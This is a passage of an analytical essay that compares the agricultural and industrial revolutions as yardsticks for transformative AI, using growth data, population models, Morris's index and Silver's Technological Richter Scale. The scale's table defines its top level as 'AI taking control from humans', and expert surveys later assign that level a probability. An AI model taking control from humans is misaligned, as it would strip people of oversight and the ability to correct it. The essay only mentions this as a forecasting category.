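In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Morris says nobody knows whether democracies or authoritarian governments will make better use of AI. He also wonders whether people would still want to make their own decisions if algorithms reliably made better ones. Ranalli is less inclined to expect a clean break, because he thinks some people in every society try to dominate and others resist them.

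The OECD found that few people use AI intensively every day, so it has not yet reorganised most people's work. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected that even if AI progressed rapidly, only about one American adult in fourteen would leave the labour force by 2050. That change would be small compared with the movement of most British workers out of farming.

However, counting people with jobs can miss a large change. A lawyer who spends the day checking an AI system's work still counts as employed. Income can also shift towards owners while everyone keeps working. Suppose AI raises a country's output from $100 to $150 while total wages stay at $60. Labour's share of income then falls from 60 to 40 percent, even if nobody loses a job. A falling labour share would point to a change in property and rank, but would not by itself show that people were living differently.

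### Fast growth without change, and change without fast growth

Suppose an economy of robots building more robots grows for ten years at about Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year, while everyone keeps the same job, home and income. The economy ends up almost 14 times as large, but daily life has not changed.

This would be hard to sustain. The part of the economy that existed at the start would make up only about 7 percent of the total, and the robots' owners could buy land, companies and political influence on a scale nobody else could match. Property and power would probably change well before most people noticed any difference in their working day.

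Suppose that employers replace each worker who costs $40,000 a year with an AI system that costs $39,000. They produce as much as before and save $1,000 a year per worker. If nearly all employers did this, total output would hardly rise at first, but almost everything they used to pay in wages would go to the owners and suppliers of AI systems. Growth could stay near 3 percent for as long as the systems remained slow or expensive to build.

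Most adults would then have no job, and the working week, the career and retirement would lose their meaning. Growth figures would look ordinary, but society would support itself in a way no earlier one had. This AI would also meet the jobs condition in Karnofsky's definition.

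## How differently the two transitions unfolded

If AI came to do most paid work, people's experience of the change would depend heavily on whether it took ten years or three hundred. The two revolutions are very different precedents. Farming began in many places and took thousands of years to displace foraging, while industry began in one country and reached much of the world within two centuries.

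| | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | At least seven to eleven regions | One, Britain |
| First signs to dominance | Roughly 2,000 to 3,500 years in the Middle East | Roughly 300 years in England |
| How it spread | In Europe, mostly by farmers moving | Mostly by countries copying machines and methods |
| Reversals | Some regions went back to eating more wild food | Some regions lost their industry to others |
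| Effect on the older economy | Mostly replaced foraging | Farm output kept rising |

Farming looks more inevitable than industry because it began independently in more than one place. *Let's go fishing* adds that people domesticated species at several separate places within each major region, and that the first domesticated species in different regions date from surprisingly similar times, around the end of the last ice age. Once the climate was suitable, somebody was probably going to start farming. Industry's single origin doesn't show that it was a fluke, because British machines reached other countries before those countries had much time to invent their own.

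### How long it took to domesticate a crop

Crop domestication may have taken thousands of years. *Human-Plant Coevolution* describes three stages: people gather wild plants, then cultivate them while they are still wild, and finally the plants become fully domesticated. Archaeological finds suggest that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years, and that the new traits could take thousands more to become universal. Archaeologists used to think the process was quick, as earlier finds from the Middle East suggested, with farmers driving the change by favouring useful plants.

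The clearest of these traits is how a cereal sheds its grain. A ripe ear of wild wheat or barley shatters and scatters its seeds, leaving smooth scars where it broke. A domesticated ear stays whole until someone threshes it, which leaves rough scars. People who harvest after much of the wild grain has fallen collect more from plants that keep their seeds. If they sow some of that grain, such plants become more common.

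Larger cereal grains appear at many Middle Eastern sites between 9700 and 8700 BC, but ears that stay whole became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BC, according to dates compiled in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* (Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues, 2026), a study of two early villages in southern Jordan. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives a similar estimate of 3,000 to 4,000 years for wheat and barley to develop both traits. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* estimates that wheat and barley ears took at least two or three thousand years to stop shattering, and suggests that rice changed in much the same way.

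Wheat was domesticated slowly. If the share of plants with whole ears rose from 10 to 90 percent in 2,000 years, their ratio to the wild type rose 81-fold, which requires an advantage of only about 0.2 percent per harvest. An advantage of 10 percent would have produced the same change in less than fifty years. Early cultivators could apparently have domesticated wheat within a lifetime, but either they weren't trying to or they kept adding wild grain to their seed.

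The Jordanian villages also show how hard it is to date the beginning of cultivation. At el-Hemmeh, barley was still wild before 8700 BC and domesticated by 7500 to 7000 BC, but its grains stayed nearly the same size. Whitlam and colleagues used carbon isotopes to estimate how much water the plants had, and found that larger grains tended to come from wetter ground. Large grains therefore don't prove that a crop was becoming domesticated. But water explained only about a quarter of the variation in size at el-Hemmeh, and barley from the other village was smaller despite growing in wetter conditions.

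The study also argues that early cultivation was a different activity from later farming. Weeds from early sites suggest that people did not till the soil every year. The villagers grew or gathered wild barley and wheat, and also ate pulses, figs and pistachios.

Some researchers dispute the slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* warns against a simple reading of the rising share of whole ears, one of the main arguments for slow domestication. About a tenth of the scars on modern wild barley are rough, so a few rough scars at an ancient site are weak evidence of domestication. But that natural rate can't explain sites where most scars are rough, and those sites appear late.

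### How farming crossed Europe

Farming reached Europe from what is now Turkey and spread at about 1 kilometre a year. Researchers estimate the speed by plotting the age of the earliest farming sites against their distance from a starting point. If a site 500 kilometres farther from that point is 500 years younger, farming advanced by 1 kilometre a year.

Fort, Pareta and Sørensen (2018), in *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, applied this method to 63 sites in Scandinavia and found that farming spread at only 0.44 to 0.66 kilometres a year. This is surprising because many archaeologists think it spread through southern Scandinavia very quickly. The estimate and the archaeologists' view could both be right if the spread slowed further north.

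Farming could have spread because farmers moved or because foragers copied them. Ancient DNA is strong evidence for migration in most of Europe. More than 90 percent of the ancestry of early farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain came from Turkey. In Scandinavia, Fort and colleagues estimate that fewer than eight foragers took up farming for every ten pioneering farmers, and that migration probably accounted for more than half of the speed at which farming spread there.

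Migration also explains why the spread was slow. In each generation, farmers can advance no farther than the greatest distance people move in that time. Studies of recent societies suggest that this limits the advance to about 3 kilometres a year over land, however fast the farmers multiply.

### A model of foragers and farmers

Within a region, farming could take over much faster than it spread across the continent. The 2025 model by Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues adapts equations that ecologists use for competing species. The Max Planck Society's *Modelling the demography of agricultural transitions* (2025) compares farmers to predators and foragers to prey, although the comparison does not require farmers to kill anyone.

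If H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers, then

yearly change in foragers = g × H × (1 − H/K) − d × H × F

yearly change in farmers = (G + m) × F × (1 − F/L) + a × d × H × F − D × H × F

K and L are the largest numbers of foragers and farmers that the region can support. The model has six other parameters:

- g and G are the growth rates of foragers and farmers when there is plenty of room;
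- m is the extra growth from farmers who arrive from elsewhere;
- d and D set how fast contact removes foragers and farmers, whether through violence, disease or people moving away;
- a is the share of these lost foragers who become farmers.

Suppose contact with farmers removes 1 percent of the foragers each year when the region has as many farmers as it once had foragers. If the number of farmers grows to one and a half times that level, contact removes 1.5 percent a year. Foragers whose population can grow by at most 1 percent a year will eventually disappear, while those whose population can grow by up to 2 percent will survive in smaller numbers.

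The researchers ran the model thousands of times with different parameters and kept the runs that best matched radiocarbon dates from three regions. In those runs, there were typically about a seventh as many farmers as foragers at the start.

| Region | Farming arrives | Farmers outnumber foragers after | Foragers disappear after | Runs in which foragers disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Spain | About 5600 BC | 175 years | 341 years | 98% |
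| Denmark | About 4000 BC | 458 years | 735 years | 45% |
| Kyushu, Japan | About 1000 BC | 417 years | 523 years | 100% |

In more than half of the Danish runs, a noticeable number of foragers remained at the end of the period. The 735-year average presumably covers only the runs in which foragers disappeared.

The shift to farming also seems to have differed by region. In Spain and Denmark, the farming population grew faster than births alone could easily explain, so newcomers probably played a large part. In Kyushu, the farming population grew more slowly and few foragers joined it, but contact with farmers reduced the number of foragers faster. Soil poorly suited to irrigated rice also delayed farming in the south of the island.

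These differences are uncertain because the model is fitted to only 58 to 102 dates per region, and many combinations of parameters fit those dates about equally well. The model also holds the climate constant. More importantly, the researchers kept only outcomes in which farming survived and left out people who went back to foraging. The model can therefore estimate how long a successful takeover lasted, but not how often farming failed.

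### Places that went back to wild food

Farming sometimes failed, at least in part. *Holocene fluctuations in human population demonstrate repeated links to food production* (Bevan, Colledge and colleagues, 2017) compiles more than 30,000 radiocarbon dates from Britain and Ireland, many from food remains. Hazelnuts were the main starchy plant food until farmers brought wheat and barley around 4000 BC. Wheat use rose sharply and then fell just as sharply, and between about 3500 and 2500 BC people went back to gathering many more hazelnuts.

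The population was falling for part of this time, and the climate was becoming colder and wetter. Bevan and colleagues think people first switched from wheat to barley, which is hardier, and later relied on cattle and hazelnuts. Changes in how people threw food away could have distorted the record, but the decline of wheat also appears in larger collections of plant remains. People had given up much of their crop farming, but they still kept cattle and grew some cereals, so they had not returned to the life of their forager ancestors.

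Other reversals were more complete. In Japan, some communities returned to hunting and gathering during the first millennium BC, as farming spread from Kyushu to the other islands. Some of the earliest farming sites near Valencia, Spain, may also have been failed attempts, though later finds suggest these sites could have led directly to the farming that followed.

### Industrial work before industrial machines

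The industrial revolution was much faster, but it also had a long beginning. *When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) reports that just under 17 percent of men in England and Wales worked in manufacturing, construction or utilities in 1381. The share reached 30 percent in 1601 and 43 percent in 1701, then hardly changed for two centuries. In France, the share was only 16 percent in the early eighteenth century.

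These figures show that most of the movement into industrial work happened before there were any factories, when carpenters, shoemakers and weavers worked by hand. To double its output, a clothmaking district had to employ roughly twice as many people. From the late eighteenth century, machines let each worker produce more, so industrial output could grow rapidly without a rising share of the workforce. Workers who left farming during the industrial revolution mostly went into services such as transport and trade, although the usual picture has them moving into factories.

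### How slowly Britain grew

Economic historians once thought British growth jumped in the late eighteenth century. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, who made the first national accounts for the period, estimated that total output was growing by about 3 percent a year by the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised their estimate sharply downwards. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, then built yearly estimates from records of farming, industry and services. The table gives growth in percent per year.

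| Period | Total output, Crafts and Harley's estimate | Total output, 2010 estimate | Industrial output, 2010 estimate | Output per person, 2010 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 2.59 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | | 2.40 | 3.01 | 1.22 |

Output per person grew by only 0.25 percent a year between 1801 and 1830. At that rate, it would take about 280 years to double. Comparing ten-year averages, which smooth out good and bad years, gives 0.42 percent. Growth in output per person passed 1 percent a year only after 1830, the conventional end of the industrial revolution.

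The older estimates were higher partly because of a weighting mistake. An influential index of industrial production covered only 56 percent of industry, and its author scaled that part up to represent the whole. This nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were in the index and grew far faster than the rest of industry. Suppose these two make up 10 percent of industry and grow by 8 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. Industry as a whole then grows by 1.7 percent, but an index with this mistake shows 2.25 percent.

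Cotton and iron were exceptional. According to Crafts, cotton alone may have produced half of all productivity gains in manufacturing. In *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution*, Antràs and Voth estimated productivity from wages and other payments instead of quantities of goods. If people earn more for the same work and the prices of what they make don't rise to match, they must be producing more. They also found fairly slow productivity growth.

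Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reports that Britain's income per person grew by 0.74 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. It had grown slightly faster in the half-centuries after the Black Death and the English Civil War, but the population was shrinking then, which left more land and tools for each person. In the early nineteenth century, incomes rose even though the population grew by 1.34 percent a year. Britain also had fewer and milder years of falling income than other countries, so it kept more of its gains.

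The slow-growth estimates are still open to challenge. *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911* (Shaw-Taylor, 2026) argues that output per manufacturing worker grew twice as fast as Crafts and Broadberry estimated. Broadberry's figures show industry's share of the workforce rising from 34 percent in 1700 to 46 percent in 1841, while Shaw-Taylor's show almost no rise among men. If fewer people joined industry than Broadberry thinks and its output grew just as much, output per worker must have grown faster. New technology would then have reached far more trades than cotton and iron, even if total output grew no faster than estimated.

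### How industry moved

Other countries industrialized later than Britain. Broadberry dates serious competition from western Europe and North America to the late nineteenth century, about a hundred years after the first cotton mills. In 1871 farming employed 22 percent of British workers but about half of those in Germany and the United States. The American share fell to Britain's 1871 level around 1930, and the German share soon after 1950.

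The greatest difference in how the two revolutions spread is probably that countries could copy British machines and methods without British workers replacing their populations. A Danish forager in 4000 BC probably had farming neighbours who had come from elsewhere, while a German textile worker in 1850 probably had German neighbours and an employer who had bought, copied or improved on a British machine.

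Industry declined in some parts of Britain as it grew in others. Norfolk was the most industrial county in England in 1700, with about 60 percent of its men in industrial work, but its wool industry then collapsed because other regions did better. Between 1761 and 1817 most English and Welsh counties became less industrial, while manufacturing became concentrated near the coalfields of the Midlands and the north-west. Norfolk's decline had a different cause from Neolithic Britain's loss of much of its wheat, which was due to the weather.

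British industry has since shrunk nationally too, from 46.5 percent of employment in 1950 to 18.4 percent in 2005. But the workers moved into services and people kept using factory goods, many of them imported, so the economy did not return to its earlier form.

### Replacing the old economy or building on it

In Hanson's account, farming mostly replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other. British records support the second point. Between the first decade of the eighteenth century and the 1860s, English farms more than doubled their net wheat output, from about 30 million to 71 million bushels a year, and nearly doubled their yield per acre.

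The number of working horses on English farms even rose over the same period, from 570,000 to 1.26 million in Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures. Tractors eventually replaced horses, but demand for horses grew during the first century of the industrial revolution.

AI could follow either pattern. If a lawyer can handle twice as many cases with an AI system, and clients bring that many, AI builds on the lawyer's work. If clients can use the AI system without the lawyer, it replaces that work. Horses worked alongside machines for more than a century and were still replaced, so an early judgment about which pattern AI is following could be wrong.

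### Whether either event was a revolution

The main objection to calling the start of farming a revolution is that it took too long. No one could have seen more than a tiny part of the change in a lifetime. Whitlam and colleagues report wide agreement that domestication was "multicentric and protracted", with crops evolving at rates comparable to those under natural selection.

*Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* justifies the word "revolution" by using a longer timescale. It describes the agricultural revolution as perhaps the most significant transition since our species began, and domestication as "exceptionally fast" in evolutionary terms. Three thousand years is about 1 percent of the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed. This argument is stronger for people than for plants, because human life changed much faster than before, while the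 crops apparently did not evolve unusually quickly.

The argument over whether industry changed suddenly is older. Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, trace it to historians of the 1920s and 1930s who emphasised that the change had developed over a long time and was incomplete. The idea of a revolution survived, and in 1968 Eric Hobsbawm called the Industrial Revolution the most fundamental transformation in recorded history. The low growth estimates of the 1980s then persuaded many historians that there had been no sharp break. Some added that landed aristocrats still held much of the power.

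Berg and Hudson first reply that the estimates are poor. The estimates miss many small firms, much of women's and children's work, and whole industries such as engineering and chemicals. The margin of error for the number of people in a broad occupation could be as high as 60 percent. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because later estimates with more data gave similar figures for total growth. But those later estimates reuse many of the same records, so Antràs and Voth's separate evidence is probably the better answer to the objection.

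Berg and Hudson's second, stronger reply is that a growth rate is a poor test of whether an economy has been transformed, because technical change and growth often happen in different industries. Papermaking adopted machines but grew slowly, while construction and coal mining grew at a respectable rate with mostly manual methods. Berg and Hudson look for the revolution in new techniques, the work of women and children, population growth and regional specialisation. Shaw-Taylor's county figures have since supported them on regional specialisation.

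Many people at the time were sure that something extraordinary was happening. In 1806 the writer Patrick Colquhoun thought it impossible to consider the progress of British manufactures "without wonder and astonishment". He was looking at cotton machinery and steam engines, which were changing quickly. National accounts also include bakers and builders, whose work had changed much less.

Crafts and Mills (2016) take a position in between in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*. They find that output per person had no lasting growth before the 1660s, and that its growth then accelerated once before the industrial revolution and again after it. They see a large rise in the growth of industrial output as the industrial revolution's distinguishing feature. British industry could therefore have been transformed well before living standards were.

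### What "precipitates" allows

Karnofsky writes that transformative AI "precipitates", or sets off, a transition, so the transition does not have to be complete, or even visible, when the AI appears. Muehlhauser remarks that AI's impact might be locked in well before it is realised.

Britain in 1830 had mills and steam engines, but incomes had barely risen. New sectors in Hanson's model also exist long before they noticeably change total growth.

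A transition can begin and still be reversible. Farmers were growing wheat in Britain by 3800 BC, but a few centuries later their descendants were gathering hazelnuts again. Farming probably became irreversible only when the population was too large to live on wild food. By 1750, most people would have starved if they had returned to foraging.

Suppose a company builds an AI system in 2030 that can do any scientist's job, and the rest of the economy takes until 2050 to reorganise around it. If nobody could realistically have stopped this, the system was transformative in 2030, even though no statistic showed it. If governments could still have banned the system in 2040, its impact was not yet locked in. Two forecasters could agree on every event in this story and still date transformative AI twenty years apart.

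This also makes the definition hard to test, because no one can confirm that an enormous impact is already on its way until the transition happens. The claim is more convincing if it explains what would prevent a reversal, such as a population that can't feed itself without farms.

### How fast AI could spread

AI might advance much faster than either revolution because it can help improve itself. Steam engines did this to some extent by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but people still had to design each better engine. If AI systems take over AI research, each generation could design the next.

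AI can also spread faster than wheat or cotton mills. At 1 kilometre a year, farming would take 3,000 years to spread 3,000 kilometres. An AI system stored in a one-terabyte file can be sent that far in about a quarter of an hour over a fast connection. The recipient needs enough chips and electricity to run it, but many customers can use a system running in a distant data centre without installing anything. AI can also help firms adopt it, by connecting itself to their records or teaching staff how to use it.

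Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI has its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

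Part of their argument is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can test a program thousands of times in an afternoon, but a hospital that changes its treatments may need years to find out whether patients are better off. The hospital also has to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Faster AI research would shorten few of these steps.

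Current use supports them so far. The OECD found that few people and firms have changed their work around AI, which shows that access to a technology can spread much faster than new ways of working. But AI has been widely available for only a few years, and cotton mills had barely raised British incomes after several decades.

The arrival of farming in Denmark is relevant to both views. Farming had reached the area just to the south by about 5200 BC, but it spread no further north for more than a thousand years. Foragers and farmers were in contact for much of this time, so the foragers presumably knew about farming and mostly chose not to adopt it. That fits the view that human choices and habits set the pace. But when farming finally spread north around 4000 BC, it came mainly with migrants, who could farm whether or not the foragers chose to.

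New firms could spread AI as migrants spread farming. An established insurance company might need ten years to reorganise around AI, while a new one that uses AI for nearly everything could take its customers in three. A new hospital would find this much harder, because it needs buildings, licences and patients who trust it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is therefore probably stronger for medicine than for insurance or software.

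## Whether one scale can hold both revolutions

The two revolutions differed in pace as much as in what they changed, so anyone who wants to say that AI is as big as either needs a scale that fits all three. The quantity on that scale would have to meet four conditions:

- It has to exist in both eras. Wages do not, because foragers had none.
- There has to be evidence of it from both eras. Nobody can survey the happiness of people who lived in 8000 BC.
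- It has to move in the same direction in both. Average height fell in many places as people took up farming, and eventually rose with industry.
- It has to apply to AI, which rules out anything that only more human beings could raise.

### Both revolutions on six measures

The farming column covers the whole farming era, up to 1500 for growth and income and up to about 1800 for the rest. The industrial column covers roughly the two centuries since, except that its growth figure is for the twentieth century.

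| Measure | Farming era | Industrial era | Larger multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of world output | 125 times the earlier rate | 65 times the earlier rate | Farming |
| World population | 167-fold | 8.3-fold | Farming |
| Energy per person, Western core | 7.6-fold | 6-fold | Nearly equal |
| Income per person | About 1.5-fold | 8-fold, or 33-fold with DeLong's allowance for new goods | Industry |
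| Life expectancy at birth | Little or no change | Up 36 years, more than double | Industry |
| Way of life | All six parts, over some 10,000 years | All six parts, over some 200 years | No number |

The agricultural revolution was larger than the industrial revolution when measured by population, but smaller when measured by income or years of life. The two were nearly the same size when measured by energy per person.

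None of the six measures meets all four conditions. Population stopped rising with output within a few generations of industrialisation, and AI could change a great deal without increasing the population. Income and life expectancy barely changed under farming, and way of life has no unit of measurement. Energy use per person rose in both eras, but AI might transform a society without raising its energy use much.

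The growth rate comes closest to a scale that can hold both revolutions. Foragers, farmers and factory workers all produced something, growth sped up both times, and AI could speed it up again. But the figures before 1800 are mostly guesses about population, and if AI remade a society while growth was 3 percent, the growth rate would not show the change.

### Amounts and multiples

The table ranks the revolutions by how many times each quantity multiplied. If we rank them by the amount added instead, industry comes first in every row that has a number. Industry added more people than farming did, and 192,000 kilocalories per person per day compared with farming's 33,000. Even the ranking for growth rate reverses, because farming raised the rate by about 0.04 percentage points and industry raised it by nearly 3.

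Charts have the same ambiguity, because linear scales show amounts and logarithmic ones show multiples. On a one-metre-tall chart of world population, running from 6 million people to 8.3 billion, the farming era takes up the lowest 12 centimetres on a linear scale and the industrial era the other 88. On a logarithmic scale, farming takes up 71 centimetres and industry 29. On an equally tall chart of energy per person, farming takes up 15 centimetres on a linear scale and 53 on a logarithmic one.

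Which chart is better depends on what the number stands for. If every additional life matters equally, adding a billion people is a thousand times as important as adding a million, and the linear chart is right. For income, equal multiples are a better guide to how much people's lives changed, because an extra $1,000 a year transforms the life of someone who earns $500 and means little to someone who earns $100,000.

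A logarithmic chart also separates size from speed, since the steepness of the line shows the growth rate. The population rise from farming is taller than the one from industry but much less steep. Someone who calls industry the bigger change may mean only that it was faster.

### Morris's index

The best-known attempt to put all of history on one numerical scale is the historian Ian Morris's index of social development. Morris wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world, so he compared how well Eastern and Western societies could get things done at different dates. He chose four traits: energy capture, organisation (using the size of the largest city as a proxy), war-making capacity and information technology.

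The society that did best on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, so a society that led on all four would score 1,000. Other scores are proportional. Americans captured 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, which earns 250 points, so the 38,000 captured in 1800 earns 41. The table gives his scores for the Western core.

| Date | Energy | Organisation | War-making | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
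| 10,000 BC | 5.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.45 |
| 7000 BC | 7.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.09 |
| AD 1 | 33.78 | 9.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 43.30 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

The farming era added 45 points and the industrial era added 856. The multiples are closer, at about 9-fold and 18-fold. The adoption of farming itself, which was over by 7000 BC in the Middle East, added less than 2 points.

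Morris took the equal weights from the anthropologist Raoul Naroll, who in 1956 saw "no obvious reason" to count one trait more than another. Morris adds that even a good reason to favour one trait today would not show that the same weights suited the past 16,000 years. But the weights are equal only in 2000. By his figures, war-making capacity has risen 500-fold since 1800 and information technology more than 800-fold, so changes in either before 1800 barely affect the index. Until the first large cities, the index measures little besides energy.

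The result depends heavily on which year anchors the scores. If the West of 1800 scored 250 points on each trait, its total would be 1,000, the foragers of 10,000 BC would score about 33, and the West of 2000 would score about 347,000. Farming would then have multiplied social development 30-fold and industry 347-fold. Industry's multiple would be more than eleven times farming's, compared with only about twice on Morris's own scores.

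Some of the scores also depend on rough judgments. For information technology, Morris multiplies the share of people who can read, write and calculate by the power of their tools. His "sense" is that the media of 2000 were about fifty times as powerful as those of 1900, and those of 1900 about five times as powerful as those of 1800. He considered using Moore's law, the observation that the cost of computing halves about every eighteen months. But the information score would then have fallen to the lowest measurable value before 1970, and he thought it ridiculous to say that the age of the moon landings had no information technology worth measuring. Speech and memory score zero throughout, so tens of thousands of years of storytelling add nothing to foragers' scores.

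Morris replies to the objection that ranking societies dehumanises them by saying that some questions can't be answered without comparing. He concedes to those who would rather use energy alone that the curve would look much the same for most of history. But during the twentieth century, information technology improved eightyfold and war-making capacity fiftyfold, while energy per person little more than doubled, so energy alone would miss much of what happened.

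Morris also says that errors of 20 percent in the scores would refute his account of East and West. Errors of that size would not affect the comparison between farming and industry, where the gap in points is nineteenfold. A more serious problem is that the index leaves out total population, the measure on which farming did best. Morris had no reason to include it, because he was not comparing the two revolutions.

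AI would register on the index through better weapons, more energy and better information tools. But the information score also depends on people's own skills. If AI did everyone's reading and arithmetic, literacy might decline and lower the score.

In 2010, Morris expected both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. For the West, that would add about 4,100 points, the largest gain in history and nearly five times what the industrial era added. But it would multiply the West's score only 5.5 times, less than either the farming era or the industrial era did.

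### Silver's Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician known for forecasting elections, takes a looser approach in his book *On the Edge*. He ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by analogy with the Richter scale for earthquakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, quotes the definitions. The lowest levels are for ideas that hardly anyone hears about. The upper half goes as follows:

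| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | A technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch | AI taking control from humans |

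The scale is logarithmic. Each level is supposed to have ten times the impact of the one below and to occur about a tenth as often. The scale includes harmful inventions as well as useful ones, so farming can be placed on it even though it made people's lives worse. It also fits AI, and people can use it to make forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the scale in a regular survey of experts on AI. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, as well as 60 forecasters with strong records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the experts gave a 32 percent chance that AI would reach at least level 9 by 2040. The examples for that level were the printing press and the Industrial Revolution.

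The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, this time with agriculture as the example for level 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports average expert probabilities of 35 percent for level 8, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

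The 35 percent for levels 9 and 10 together is perhaps the nearest thing to an expert forecast of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. But it sets a lower bar than his definition, because level 9 also includes the printing press. Muehlhauser's charts show no visible effect of printing on human well-being. Morris tried doubling the information scores to give printing more weight, and his linear chart looked the same.

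The experts may also be too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But the forecast covered only software, and an AI that writes good programs may still take decades to change how most people live.

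Averaging the levels hides how much weight the experts put on extreme outcomes. If each level has ten times the impact of the last, a level 10 technology has 100 times the impact of a level 8 one. The average level is only about 8, but the experts' probabilities then imply an average impact about 14 times that of level 8, which is above level 9. Four fifths of that impact comes from the 11 percent chance of level 10.

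Silver never says what quantity increases tenfold with each step on his scale. Even for earthquakes, "ten times" needs explaining, because a magnitude 7 earthquake shakes the ground ten times as far as a magnitude 6 but releases about 32 times the energy. Seismologists have instruments to measure earthquakes, but no instrument measures the impact of the wheel. Mowshowitz objects to Silver's placing blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, above the microwave oven. He compares an estimate of $4.5 trillion for the time that microwaves have saved with about $2 trillion for the value of all cryptocurrency. He had to choose a unit to make this comparison, and someone who chose a different one might rank the two technologies differently.

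The entries also differ in kind. Agriculture is a way of life that took thousands of years to develop, while the printing press is a machine. Silver puts electricity and cars at level 8, but both belong to the wider industrial change that the survey puts at level 9. Silver includes nuclear weapons at level 9 mainly because of their potential effects, whereas agriculture is there because of effects it has already had. Rarity is no better guide, because printing, industry and nuclear weapons all arrived within about 500 years.

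Both revolutions fit on this scale, but only because people have agreed to call them a 9. An event at 9.0 would have about an eighth of the impact of one at 9.9, so we can't tell from their shared level which revolution was larger.

### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI will bring change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reports. At Stanford in 2026 he explained that "10 times faster" meant a decade instead of a century. According to the transcript in McDowell (2026), he multiplied the two tens to get "a hundred X" and said even that was probably an underestimate.

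"Ten times faster" is easy to calculate given a measure and a starting date. In the figures Muehlhauser uses, world income per person rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000, from roughly $200 to $6,539, or 1.8 percent a year. The same rise in 20 years would require growth of about 19 percent a year. Without DeLong's allowance for new goods, the rise was eightfold, and repeating it in 20 years would require 11 percent a year.

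Hassabis speaks of one century, though, and in the same figures income rose only 3.4-fold between 1800 and 1900. Income would have to grow 13 percent a year to repeat that rise in a decade.

"Ten times bigger" is harder to interpret because it could mean at least three things. For each meaning, the table starts from the 33-fold rise and uses a period of 20 years.

| Meaning | Income per person multiplied by | Growth needed per year |
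|---|---|---|
| Ten times the dollars gained | 11 | 13% |
| Ten times the final multiple | 330 | 34% |
| Ten industrial revolutions in a row | 1.5 quadrillion | 470% |

The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, comes close to describing ten industrial revolutions in a row, though that reading may sound unfair. If each revolution multiplied the income left by the previous one by 33, income would grow by a factor of about 1.5 quadrillion, which is absurdly large.

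The smallest reading, ten times the dollars gained, is odd for a different reason. It requires only an 11-fold rise in income, because people start from $6,539 instead of $200. An AI boom could therefore be ten times as big as the industrial revolution in dollars gained but only a third as big in the multiple by which income rises.

The figure of a hundred is correct only if the gain is measured in dollars. Income rose by about $32 a year on average over the two centuries. A gain ten times as large in 20 years would be about $3,200 a year, or a hundred times as much. If income instead rose 330-fold in those 20 years, it would grow 34 percent a year, about 19 times the original rate of 1.8 percent.

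The remark sounds stranger when applied to other measures. Ten times the gain in life expectancy would be another 360 years, and ten times the population multiple would mean 690 billion people. On Silver's scale, though, an event ten times bigger than a level 9 is a level 10.

Hassabis probably did not intend any of these calculations. He was telling an audience to prepare for something enormous. The Press and Journal quotes him elsewhere comparing human-level AI with "the advent of electricity or even fire", as if both were bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Silver puts electricity a level below fire. Hassabis's remark to that audience works well as a warning, but as a forecast it could mean growth of 13 percent or 470 percent.

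### Three ways to apply the definition

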